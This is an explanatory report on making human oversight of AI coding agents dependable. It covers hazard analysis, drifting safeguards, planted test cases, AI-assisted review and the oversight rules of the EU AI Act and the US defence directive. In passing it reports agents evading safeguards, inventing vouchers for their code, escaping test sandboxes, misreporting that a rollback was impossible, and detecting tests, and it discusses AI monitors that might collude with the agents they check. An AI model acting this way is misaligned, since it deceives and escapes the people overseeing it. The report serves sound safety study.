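Carlucci and colleagues also report that an executive in charge of safety can widen a model's deployment by letting staff use it temporarily before a full audit, but they found nobody with matching authority to narrow it. Their own table weakens this finding, because it gives the same executive the power to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. A smaller but important gap remains, since the documents name nobody who can pull back a model already in use when people start to doubt it.

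Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that what is missing from OpenAI's documents may still exist inside the company. OpenAI paused its models several times in the summer of 2026, so someone there evidently had the authority to do it. But an engineer on call at night has to know who that person is, and an auditor cannot check this authority if the company has never publicly said who holds it.

### How ordinary work weakens the safeguards

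The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), developed by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, starts from the fact that ordinary work varies. A developer writes some instructions precisely and others vaguely, and a reviewer reads some changes more closely than others. Analysts ask what happens when several of these variations combine, even though each is acceptable on its own.

In Carlucci and colleagues' model, the crucial decision is whether to merge the agent's code. The reviewer has the developer's endorsement, the code with the agent's explanation, and the company's rules on review. She should also have the monitor's risk score, but it may arrive after she has decided. The analysis produced four patterns.

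The first is correlated drift. Staff grant exceptions to permissions, delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave the review rules unchanged as the amount of code grows. The same pressures act on every safeguard, so they all weaken together. Suppose four safeguards each independently miss 10% of dangerous changes. All four then miss one dangerous change in 10,000 (0.1⁴). If each miss rate doubles to 20%, all four miss 16 in 10,000, a sixteenfold increase in the company's risk. Someone who checked only one safeguard would see its misses double and could underestimate that increase.

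Kroll and colleagues describe how Silicon Valley Bank loosened a safeguard. A test by its risk staff correctly showed that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank, and they responded by changing the assumptions in their model. About two and a half years later, losses from rising rates set off the run that destroyed the bank.

Quiet periods can also make automatic controllers less accurate. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes controllers from the 1970s and 1980s that adjusted their own settings to the process they controlled. While the process was steady, they received too little information to keep those settings accurate. The settings drifted until the process suddenly began to swing, which gave the controller enough information to correct them. Similarly, a monitoring team that deletes every rule that hasn't triggered may discover that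 it needed one only after something goes wrong.

The second pattern is a sudden change of model. A company can replace its agent's model overnight, while its monitoring and review rules still suit the old one. AISI made a similar mistake when it gave newer models the internet access it had allowed earlier ones.

In the third pattern, the agent's code becomes the standard by which people judge its later code. Suppose the agent wrongly decides that a security check is unnecessary, removes it, and writes a test that passes without it. Later the agent reads that code as an example of how the company works and removes similar checks elsewhere. A reviewer who compares the new code with the old finds that they match, and the tests pass.

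In the fourth pattern, a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation before its code tends to check whether the code does what the agent intended, and may not ask whether the intention was sound. Carlucci and colleagues argue that this affects careful reviewers as well as hurried ones, so more time would not solve the problem. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study often accepted wrong answers for a similar reason.

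### How far to trust the findings

Carlucci and colleagues have not confirmed that any of the four patterns occurs at an AI developer. Analysts who use FRAM are supposed to watch people work, but public documents describe only how the work should go. The study of a software company by He and colleagues only partly supports the first pattern, because reviewers' workload grew without a measured fall in quality.

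FRAM also assumes that nobody is deliberately trying to get around the safeguards. Several agents did so in the summer of 2026, and one invented people to vouch for its code. The fourth pattern would be much more dangerous with an agent that wrote its explanations to mislead reviewers than with an honest agent that had a blind spot. STPA depends less on this assumption, because its list of causes includes false feedback and an agent that acts quickly when it detects a coming shutdown.

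Language models helped with all three analyses. One generated the 250 scenarios, another sorted them, and a model suggested candidate patterns for FRAM. People checked the results, but they can't check a scenario that no model produced and no person thought of. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to analysis tools of this kind. The hazards it identifies include unlogged requests to the model and a tampered description of the system that steers the whole analysis.

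The paper appeared in June 2026, before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and several of its scenarios resemble what happened there. The resemblance is only mildly encouraging, because with 35 broad types of cause, almost any incident would resemble some of them. Carlucci and colleagues reasonably decline to rank the hazards, since they lack data on how often each occurs, but this means a safety team can't tell from the long list what to fix first.

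It is still uncertain whether STPA, when applied to AI, finds more than experienced engineers would find without it. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) cite a 2025 study by Simon Mylius in which STPA identified causes that a less structured analysis might miss. They did not compare STPA with other methods themselves. Their co-author Sean Fillingham also worked on the Carlucci study, so their paper is not fully independent of that study.

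### From hazards to rules

Barrett and colleagues used STPA to build a general table of ways people could lose control of an AI system. They expect commands with the wrong timing or duration to be the hardest to prevent, because an AI system can be much faster than the person controlling it. They note that analysts have already applied the method to organisations where a chief executive controls thousands of people who collectively know far more than she does. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because employees work at about her speed and thousands of them would find it hard to coordinate a deception.

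Their detailed analysis covers a human controller and one AI system in operation. It leaves out self-improving systems and groups of agents, and they say it is an open question whether the method would work for AI far more capable than people. They think that if the method showed that no effective control structure was possible, designers should conclude that they must not build the system. Bainbridge said much the same about industrial processes in 1983.

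Doshi and colleagues go on to turn hazards into rules that software can enforce. For the calendar agent, they start from what people value, such as the user's privacy, and ask what the agent could do to damage it. They then put the agent's possible actions into four groups:

- The software always blocks an email containing details that are private from its recipient.
- It requires one email to every participant after each change to a meeting.
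- It permits that first email without asking the user whether to send it.
- It asks the user before including private information.

The user therefore has to answer only when her answer could prevent a loss, which should leave her more attention for each question. A program separate from the agent would enforce the rules, so safety would not depend on the agent following them.

Doshi and colleagues tested the idea on a mathematical model of the agent, with a tool that checks every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. The tool quickly found leaks when the model had no rules but found none once the rules were added, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. The guarantee holds only if someone has correctly labelled the appointment as private. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the program that would enforce the rules, and they limit the proposal to agents with narrow tasks.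 A coding agent that can run almost any command is much harder to describe this way.

### The organisation around the agent

Kroll and colleagues doubt that any analysis can make AI safe if the organisation ignores the findings. They draw six lessons from earlier disasters: organisations underestimate risks, reward the wrong things, rush, suppress bad news, assume that safe parts make a safe system, and leave hard decisions to the people at the bottom. Their examples of suppressed bad news include Meta, whose chief operating officer had a conference room named "Only Good News".

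They regard a human in the loop as a common way of leaving decisions to the people at the bottom of an organization. A hospital that buys a medical chatbot may avoid deciding whether the chatbot is suitable by making a nurse responsible for checking its advice. If it recommends a harmful drug and she misses the error, she gets the blame. Her check may still prevent some harm, but it lets managers postpone a decision that only they can make.

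Kroll and colleagues argue that permission to object achieves little unless the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat certain objections as decisive. Large internet companies do something like this to keep their services running. A service that is allowed to be unavailable 0.1% of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up that time, the company delays new features. Managers can override the rule but must explain why afterwards. The arrangement works partly because outages cost the company money, and Kroll and colleagues expect that regulators will have to apply pressure where safety is not profitable.

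Perrow feared that every added safeguard would also add complexity. Kroll and colleagues follow Leveson in answering that a new control can help if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the system and keep checking it against that model. They prefer a redesign that removes the hazard, since this can reduce both risk and complexity. They also warn that a more detailed model may make it easier for people to mistake a passed analysis for a safe system.

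In Anthropic's breaches, one model stopped when it recognised that its target was real and another carried on, so the model's own behaviour mattered as well as the faulty test arrangements. Kroll and colleagues therefore go too far when they reject the idea of risk "from AI" and locate danger only in the wider system. Carlucci and colleagues account better for the model's behaviour by treating the agent as a controller that can itself give unsafe commands.

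In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, Dietterich (2018) had proposed that people and AI should work together as a high reliability organisation wherever mistakes could be catastrophic. The AI would look for near misses, keep track of who knows what, and send each problem to the right person. It would also watch the people for complacency and overconfidence, and have the power to halt operations if it found either.

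That last power is the most doubtful part of the proposal, because an AI monitor may share the blind spots of the agent it watches. The proposal also faces the earlier objection that AI models change much faster than the technology on an aircraft carrier.

Dietterich also argued that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organisation cannot become highly reliable. In 15 trials of face recognition at public events, police in South Wales found 234 people with outstanding warrants and received 2,451 false alarms, about 91% of all alarms. Dietterich thought staff with time to check each alarm could handle that error rate, but an officer with a body camera, facing someone who may be armed, could not. By the same reasoning, a company that needs an hour to stop a coding agent should not let the agent's changes go live in twenty minutes.

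## What makes human oversight more dependable, and do laws require it?

A company in that position can stop its agent faster or hold changes back for longer. Either would give a person enough time to intervene, which is one of five conditions for stopping an autonomous system. She must also see the dangerous action, understand it, and have the authority and the will to object, and the system must stop when she tells it to. Remedies exist for all five conditions, but some remedies have much better evidence than others.

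### Less power and more time

A coding agent that can write to only one folder can't delete the company's customer database, even if the developer approves the deletion. Security engineers call this kind of restriction least privilege. It also saves the developer's attention, because actions inside a safe boundary need no permission prompt. Anthropic reported in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) that a sandbox cut these prompts by 84% in its own use of Claude Code.

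That figure measures interruptions, not harm prevented. A boundary can also have holes. In 2026, agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from tests that their developers believed were isolated. Someone should therefore try to break through the boundary before an agent does.

Making an action reversible gives the person longer to notice a mistake. If deleted files go to a holding area for 30 days, a developer who approves the wrong deletion has a month to recover them. Jason Lemkin, the user whose agent deleted the executives' records in July 2025, reported that the agent told him a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and it worked. A rollback can't recall a leaked password or a sent email, so actions that can't be undone most need approval beforehand.

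Designers can also make a system stop when nobody responds. An approval prompt already works this way, whereas the Patriot missile system in automatic mode fired unless someone intervened. If an agent runs for hours, a company could have the agent's permissions expire every 30 minutes unless a person renews them.

Railways have long used this idea in the dead man's pedal, which applies the brakes if the driver's foot comes off it. On 31 January 2003, a driver near Waterfall, south of Sydney, had a heart attack, and the weight of his legs apparently held the pedal down. The train derailed on a curve, killing seven people. A guard on board could have applied the emergency brake but did not. Such a safeguard has to detect whether someone is paying attention, which is harder than detecting a foot on a pedal or a click on a button.

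### What the reviewer looks at

Reviewing a plan lets a person make one decision about the purpose of the work instead of many about its details. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju (2025) tested this approach with 248 people on tasks that included booking flights and paying credit card bills. The agents could do well when the plan was good and the user helped carry it out, but people also tended to trust plans that were plausible but wrong.

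Reviewing an agent's plan is a useful addition to having a person approve dangerous steps, but a poor substitute for it. The agent can depart from an approved plan, and a plan to "clean up old files" doesn't show which files the agent will choose.

The reviewer also needs information that does not come from the agent. The student who recognised the malicious code in AISI's test opened the code itself, and the Qantas captain could compare his display with other instruments. A developer asked to approve a deletion could get a list of the folder's contents directly from the operating system. The list helps only if she looks at it, and Skitka's students often ignored accurate gauges on the same screen.

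Designers can make it harder for people to approve an AI system's suggestion without examining it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested screens that made people decide before they saw the suggestion, or wait for it. The 199 participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these screens than with ordinary explanations. But they liked the most effective designs least, so a company that chooses its approval screen by user satisfaction may well choose a bad one.

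### Planted test cases

Airports counter screeners' tendency to miss rare targets with software that inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. If a screener misses it, the program alerts her, and her employer gets a record of how often she catches such images.

In *Prevalence Effects in Newly Trained Airport Checkpoint Screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) had 125 newly trained American screeners search five blocks of simulated bags. In the first three blocks, at most 5% of the bags contained a threat and the screeners got no feedback. In the fourth, half the bags contained a threat and the screeners got feedback. The fifth was like the first three.

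The screeners found a larger share of the threats when threats were common. They also did better in the fifth block than in the first three, so a burst of common targets seems to help for at least a while afterwards, though practice may account for part of the gain. The screeners were also being evaluated at the end of their training, when people are probably more alert than they are years into the job.

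Testing screeners with planted images has not made checkpoints reliable. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers had got mock weapons or explosives past American airport security in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests covered the whole checkpoint, including body searches, so they don't measure how well screeners read X-rays. They do show that an organisation can test one part of its security every day and still be very weak overall.

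A company could do the same with approval prompts. Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 requests, one of which is dangerous. Adding 20 harmless copies of dangerous requests would raise the share she should catch from 0.1% to about 2%. If she catches 80 of the first 100 planted requests, her true catch rate on similar requests is probably between 71% and 87%.

Planted cases are much better at disproving the strong claim than at supporting it. That claim can require a reviewer who misses no more than about one dangerous action in 2,000, and showing with 95% confidence that she is that good would take about 6,000 planted cases without a single miss:

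(1 − 1/2,000)^6,000 ≈ 0.05

At 20 planted cases per 1,000 requests, it takes 300,000 requests to test a reviewer on 6,000 planted cases. Missing three of the first 20 is already enough to show that a reviewer is unreliable. The test covers only dangers that someone thought to plant.

### Training, rest and authority

Warning people that a machine makes mistakes has little effect compared with letting them experience one. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) studied 24 people who used a computer's advice to diagnose faults in a simulated plant. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. The study was small, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

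European rules require baggage screeners to take a break or change tasks after 20 minutes at the X-ray screen. In *Time on Task and Task Load in Visual Inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and Sterchi (2023) tested longer sessions at an international airport over four months. Twenty-two screeners worked for up to an hour and 19 kept to 20 minutes. The longer sessions did not measurably worsen performance when the flow of bags was light or average. When the flow was heavy, the screeners sped up and caught fewer of the threats as time went on.

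This suggests that limiting how many agent requests a person reviews per hour may matter more than limiting the hours they work. A company that doubles its agents' output without adding reviewers increases the number of requests each person has to review per hour.

It is easy to give overseers authority on paper. Protecting people who raise a false alarm, as aircraft carriers do, also makes them more willing to object. Researchers can't run a randomised trial of that protection on a flight deck, but they could run one with code reviewers.

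### Review assisted by other AI systems

If agents produce more than people can read, a company can have another AI system read the output first and refer doubtful cases to a person. Anthropic's classifier does part of this job, and it blocked far more dangerous commands than human testers refused. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that let a weaker supervisor check a stronger system.

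Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested one such method in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges chose between two answers to a question about a story they were not allowed to read. They were right 60% of the time without help and 88% of the time after reading a debate between two AI models, each defending one of the answers. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine, so the judges had some information that didn't depend on the debaters' honesty.

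In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code, and it caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone, but reported fewer that did not exist. They therefore helped mainly by removing false alarms, rather than by catching bugs the critic had missed.

Such help may weaken as the gap in ability grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* by having models play games in which one player supervises the other. They used Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players, in which the weaker player's chance of winning is

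P = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

The chance is 50% with no gap, 24% with a gap of 200 points, 9% at 400 and 1% at 800. A model's score in a particular oversight game can rise faster or slower than its general ability, so Engels and colleagues estimated the relationship separately for each game. They then calculated how well a chain of models, each supervising a slightly stronger one, could bridge a 400-point gap in general ability.

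| Game | Estimated chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, in which players try to identify a hidden culprit | 13.5% |
| Finding a flaw that the other model has hidden in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

A chain has the further weakness that every link must hold, just as all five conditions must hold for a human reviewer.

These numbers come from games in which a stronger system tries to beat its supervisor. Most agents are not trying to deceive anyone most of the time, and a supervisor outside a game can have advantages such as extra time, better tools and access to the agent's records, so the percentages are a poor forecast for any real company. The direction of the results is more credible than their size, and the code game, which most resembles a reviewer's work, had one of the worst results.

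### Who checks the assistant?

A person who uses an AI assistant because she can't read everything herself has to trust it, and it may share the blind spots of the agent it is checking. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves, and that different models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved. Adding more assistants won't catch errors that they all miss, and the same is true of human reviewers who read the same misleading summary.

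The assistant could also give a slanted account, as METR found when GPT-5.6 Sol took the point of view of the agents whose records it was reading. Worse, an assistant could deliberately help the agent it is supposed to check.

AI assistants are easier to test than people in one respect, because a company can run 6,000 planted cases through a model in an afternoon without tiring it. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports that models can now often detect when someone is testing them, which makes the results less trustworthy. Airport screeners know that some images are false but have to treat each one as real because they can't tell which, whereas a model that can identify the planted cases can treat them differently from real ones.

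Casper and Mindermann describe the unverified alignment of AI overseers as a core research gap, and say that AI developers' growing use of AI to supervise AI makes it worse. Nobody has a general solution. A company can reduce the problem by using an assistant from a different developer, giving it the agent's raw commands, and having people check a random sample of the cases it passed as safe. Without that sample, reviewers would see only the cases the assistant referred to them and could not discover the ones it missed.

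### What the Singapore Consensus asks for

The Singapore Consensus came out of a meeting in May 2026 and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from AI companies, universities and government institutes. Its main report sets research priorities, and a companion report gives ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. Two of those principles deal directly with the person who supervises an agent.

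Interruptibility means that people can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the controls. The companion report recommends that developers build these controls outside the agent's own reasoning. It also recommends intermediate responses, such as slowing or isolating the agent, so that a worried supervisor does not have to choose between doing nothing and shutting everything down. Whoever runs the agent's environment is responsible for both halting the agent and undoing its effects.

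This requires more than a stop button. It would cover cases where a company stops an agent on time but the agent's code continues towards release. "At any point" will be hard to achieve, though, because some actions can't safely be left half-finished and others can't be reversed.

The companion report acknowledges that people can't approve every action an agent takes during long tasks. It recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. Singapore's framework for agents, which the report cites, lists four triggers for approval: high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits the user has set. Between those points, people can monitor the agent, review its actions in batches or use AI assistance.

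The report also says that companies can relax approval requirements once an agent has proved reliable. That is sensible where errors would be mild, but where they would be severe, the agent needs a very long record of reliability first. After 30,000 actions without a failure, a company can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 10,000. Relaxing requirements one at a time can also gradually weaken oversight, so the company should decide beforehand what would make it tighten them again.

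The companion report mostly collects what companies and governments say they do, and it acknowledges that the practices vary in maturity. Agreement among so many contributors is evidence that the principles are reasonable, but not that they work. Companies don't have to follow them.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The best-known legal requirement for human oversight is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. It covers AI systems that the act classes as high-risk, such as those that identify people at a distance, help select job applicants or form part of certain regulated products. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

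The people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, monitor it, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. Article 26 adds that organisations using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

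That covers four of the five conditions fairly well. The article only implies the need for time, since nobody can oversee a system "effectively" if every warning arrives too late. It also doesn't set a detection rate or explicitly require anyone to measure one. A regulator could read "effectively" as requiring that measurement, and technical standards may eventually require it too.

*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that more accurate systems are harder to supervise because people trust them more and so notice fewer of their failures. It claims that Article 14 neither acknowledges nor seriously addresses such problems. Article 14 does mention automation bias, so it is too strong to say the problems go unacknowledged, but it is fair to say they are not seriously addressed. Being aware of a bias is a weak defence against it.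 The students who distrusted their aid, for example, followed it anyway.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list, Article 14 prohibits anyone from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. A recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya allows one of them to be the person operating the system, and both to work for the same organisation. Separate confirmation is especially important because two colleagues who look at the same pair of blurred photographs will probably make some of the same mistakes.

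The two-person check does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under European or national law. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so the exception can remove the check where people may need it most. The act still restricts police use of live face recognition in other ways.

Article 14 does not apply yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it from 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, including biometric ones, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. Companies therefore do not have to follow the two-person check until December 2027. The Commission's text as of 27 July 2026 shows no change to the article's wording.

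### Directive 3000.09

Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter issued the US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The January 2023 version, *DoDD 3000.09* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a human in the loop. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly equates the Pentagon's "semi-autonomous" weapons with a human in the loop and its "operator-supervised" weapons with a human on the loop. The policy also allows weapons that select and attack targets with no human in or on the loop, after a review by senior officials. Breaking Defense reported when the directive was released in 2023 that it does not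 prohibit any particular weapon.

In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level of human judgment differs between weapons and situations. A good argument for this flexibility is that a person who must approve each shot may be too slow to stop a salvo of missiles. The judgment that matters may be a commander's decision to switch on the system in a particular place for a particular period. But a standard this flexible is hard to violate. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had authority to hold fire, and before the shootdown an official could have called that level of control appropriate.

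The Department of Defense directive is stricter about testing and requires a weapon to have demonstrated its performance and reliability under realistic conditions. A weapon that can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must end the attack or request further instructions, which is a form of stopping when no answer comes.

| Condition | Article 14 | Directive 3000.09 (2023) |
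|---|---|---|
| She sees the action | Ability to monitor operation and detect anomalies | Feedback on the system's status |
| She understands it | Knowledge of the system's limits; awareness of automation bias | Training; controls that trained operators can readily understand |
| She has the authority and will | Power to disregard or override the output | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" |
| She acts in time | No explicit rule | Limits on the time and area of an attack |
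| The system obeys | A stop button or similar procedure | Clear procedures for switching functions off |

The directive may be changing. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by early September, and yearly reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary about the risks of a rapid revision, particularly one that shortened testing or reduced operators' ability to exercise judgement.

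Congress may put the standard into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee included "appropriate levels of human judgment" in its draft defence bill for 2027. A future secretary would find a law harder to change than a directive. But as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out, the draft does not specify what that judgment would involve.

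Neither Article 14 of the AI Act nor the Department of Defense's directive would have required anyone to approve the steps of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include hacking tests inside an AI company, and the directive doesn't cover cyberspace capabilities or systems that aren't weapons. Ordinary coding agents usually fall outside both rules too.

MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 and requires Pentagon software teams to treat AI-generated code as unverified. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety. Concentrating human review on critical changes is a good use of limited attention, but whether the reviews find problems will depend on how many changes each reviewer gets.

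### When the requirement itself does harm

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He objected that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them, and that the policies nevertheless make it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems. For example, an agency that wants to use a dubious algorithm to predict crime can answer its critics by pointing to the officer who makes the final decision, instead of having to defend the algorithm.

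Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan. Leins and Kaspersen, writing for the Carnegie Council, similarly think it more useful to ask whether automation is the right choice at all.

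Green's argument is strongest where human oversight is the main reason for allowing the system. It is weaker where the system would otherwise run unsupervised, because even a reviewer who catches a third of the errors prevents some harm. His proposal handles this case better than his criticism does, since an agency could still keep such a reviewer if it honestly reported how few errors the reviewer catches.

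In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argued that after an accident, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Two of her cases are Three Mile Island and Air France 447, where public accounts focused on the operators even though designers and managers had shaped what they saw. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while the test car's operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

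Elish did not claim that operators are always blameless, and the Tempe operator had been streaming a television show. But blaming one person can end the inquiry, because a company that can attribute each accident to a careless reviewer has less reason to fix the screen, the workload or the agent.

### Keeping a person who can answer for the decision

A person may still be worth keeping in the loop even if she rarely detects errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) points out that lawmakers put people into automated systems for many reasons besides correcting mistakes. A person can give reasons for a decision, treat someone affected by it with respect, slow the process down or bear legal responsibility. For example, a man whose benefits an algorithm has cut off may want an official he can question and, if necessary, take to court.

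Holding people accountable can also make them somewhat better at detecting errors. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some participants that they would have to account for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Those participants made fewer of the errors that automation encourages.

Holding reviewers responsible for their decisions makes oversight more dependable only if they are able to be more careful. A reviewer who handles 500 approvals a day doesn't have time to check each one carefully, however strong her reason to do so. She may also learn to refuse everything or hide her mistakes.

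The accountability argument therefore supports naming someone with more power than the person who clicks "approve". The manager who decides how many requests each reviewer gets, or the executive who decides to deploy the agent, can change the conditions that cause reviewers to miss problems. A military commander who switches a weapon to automatic mode is in a similar position. A reviewer can reasonably answer for ignoring a clear warning she had time to read, but whoever designed her job should answer for the miss if the warning came too late or looked like the 300 harmless ones before it.
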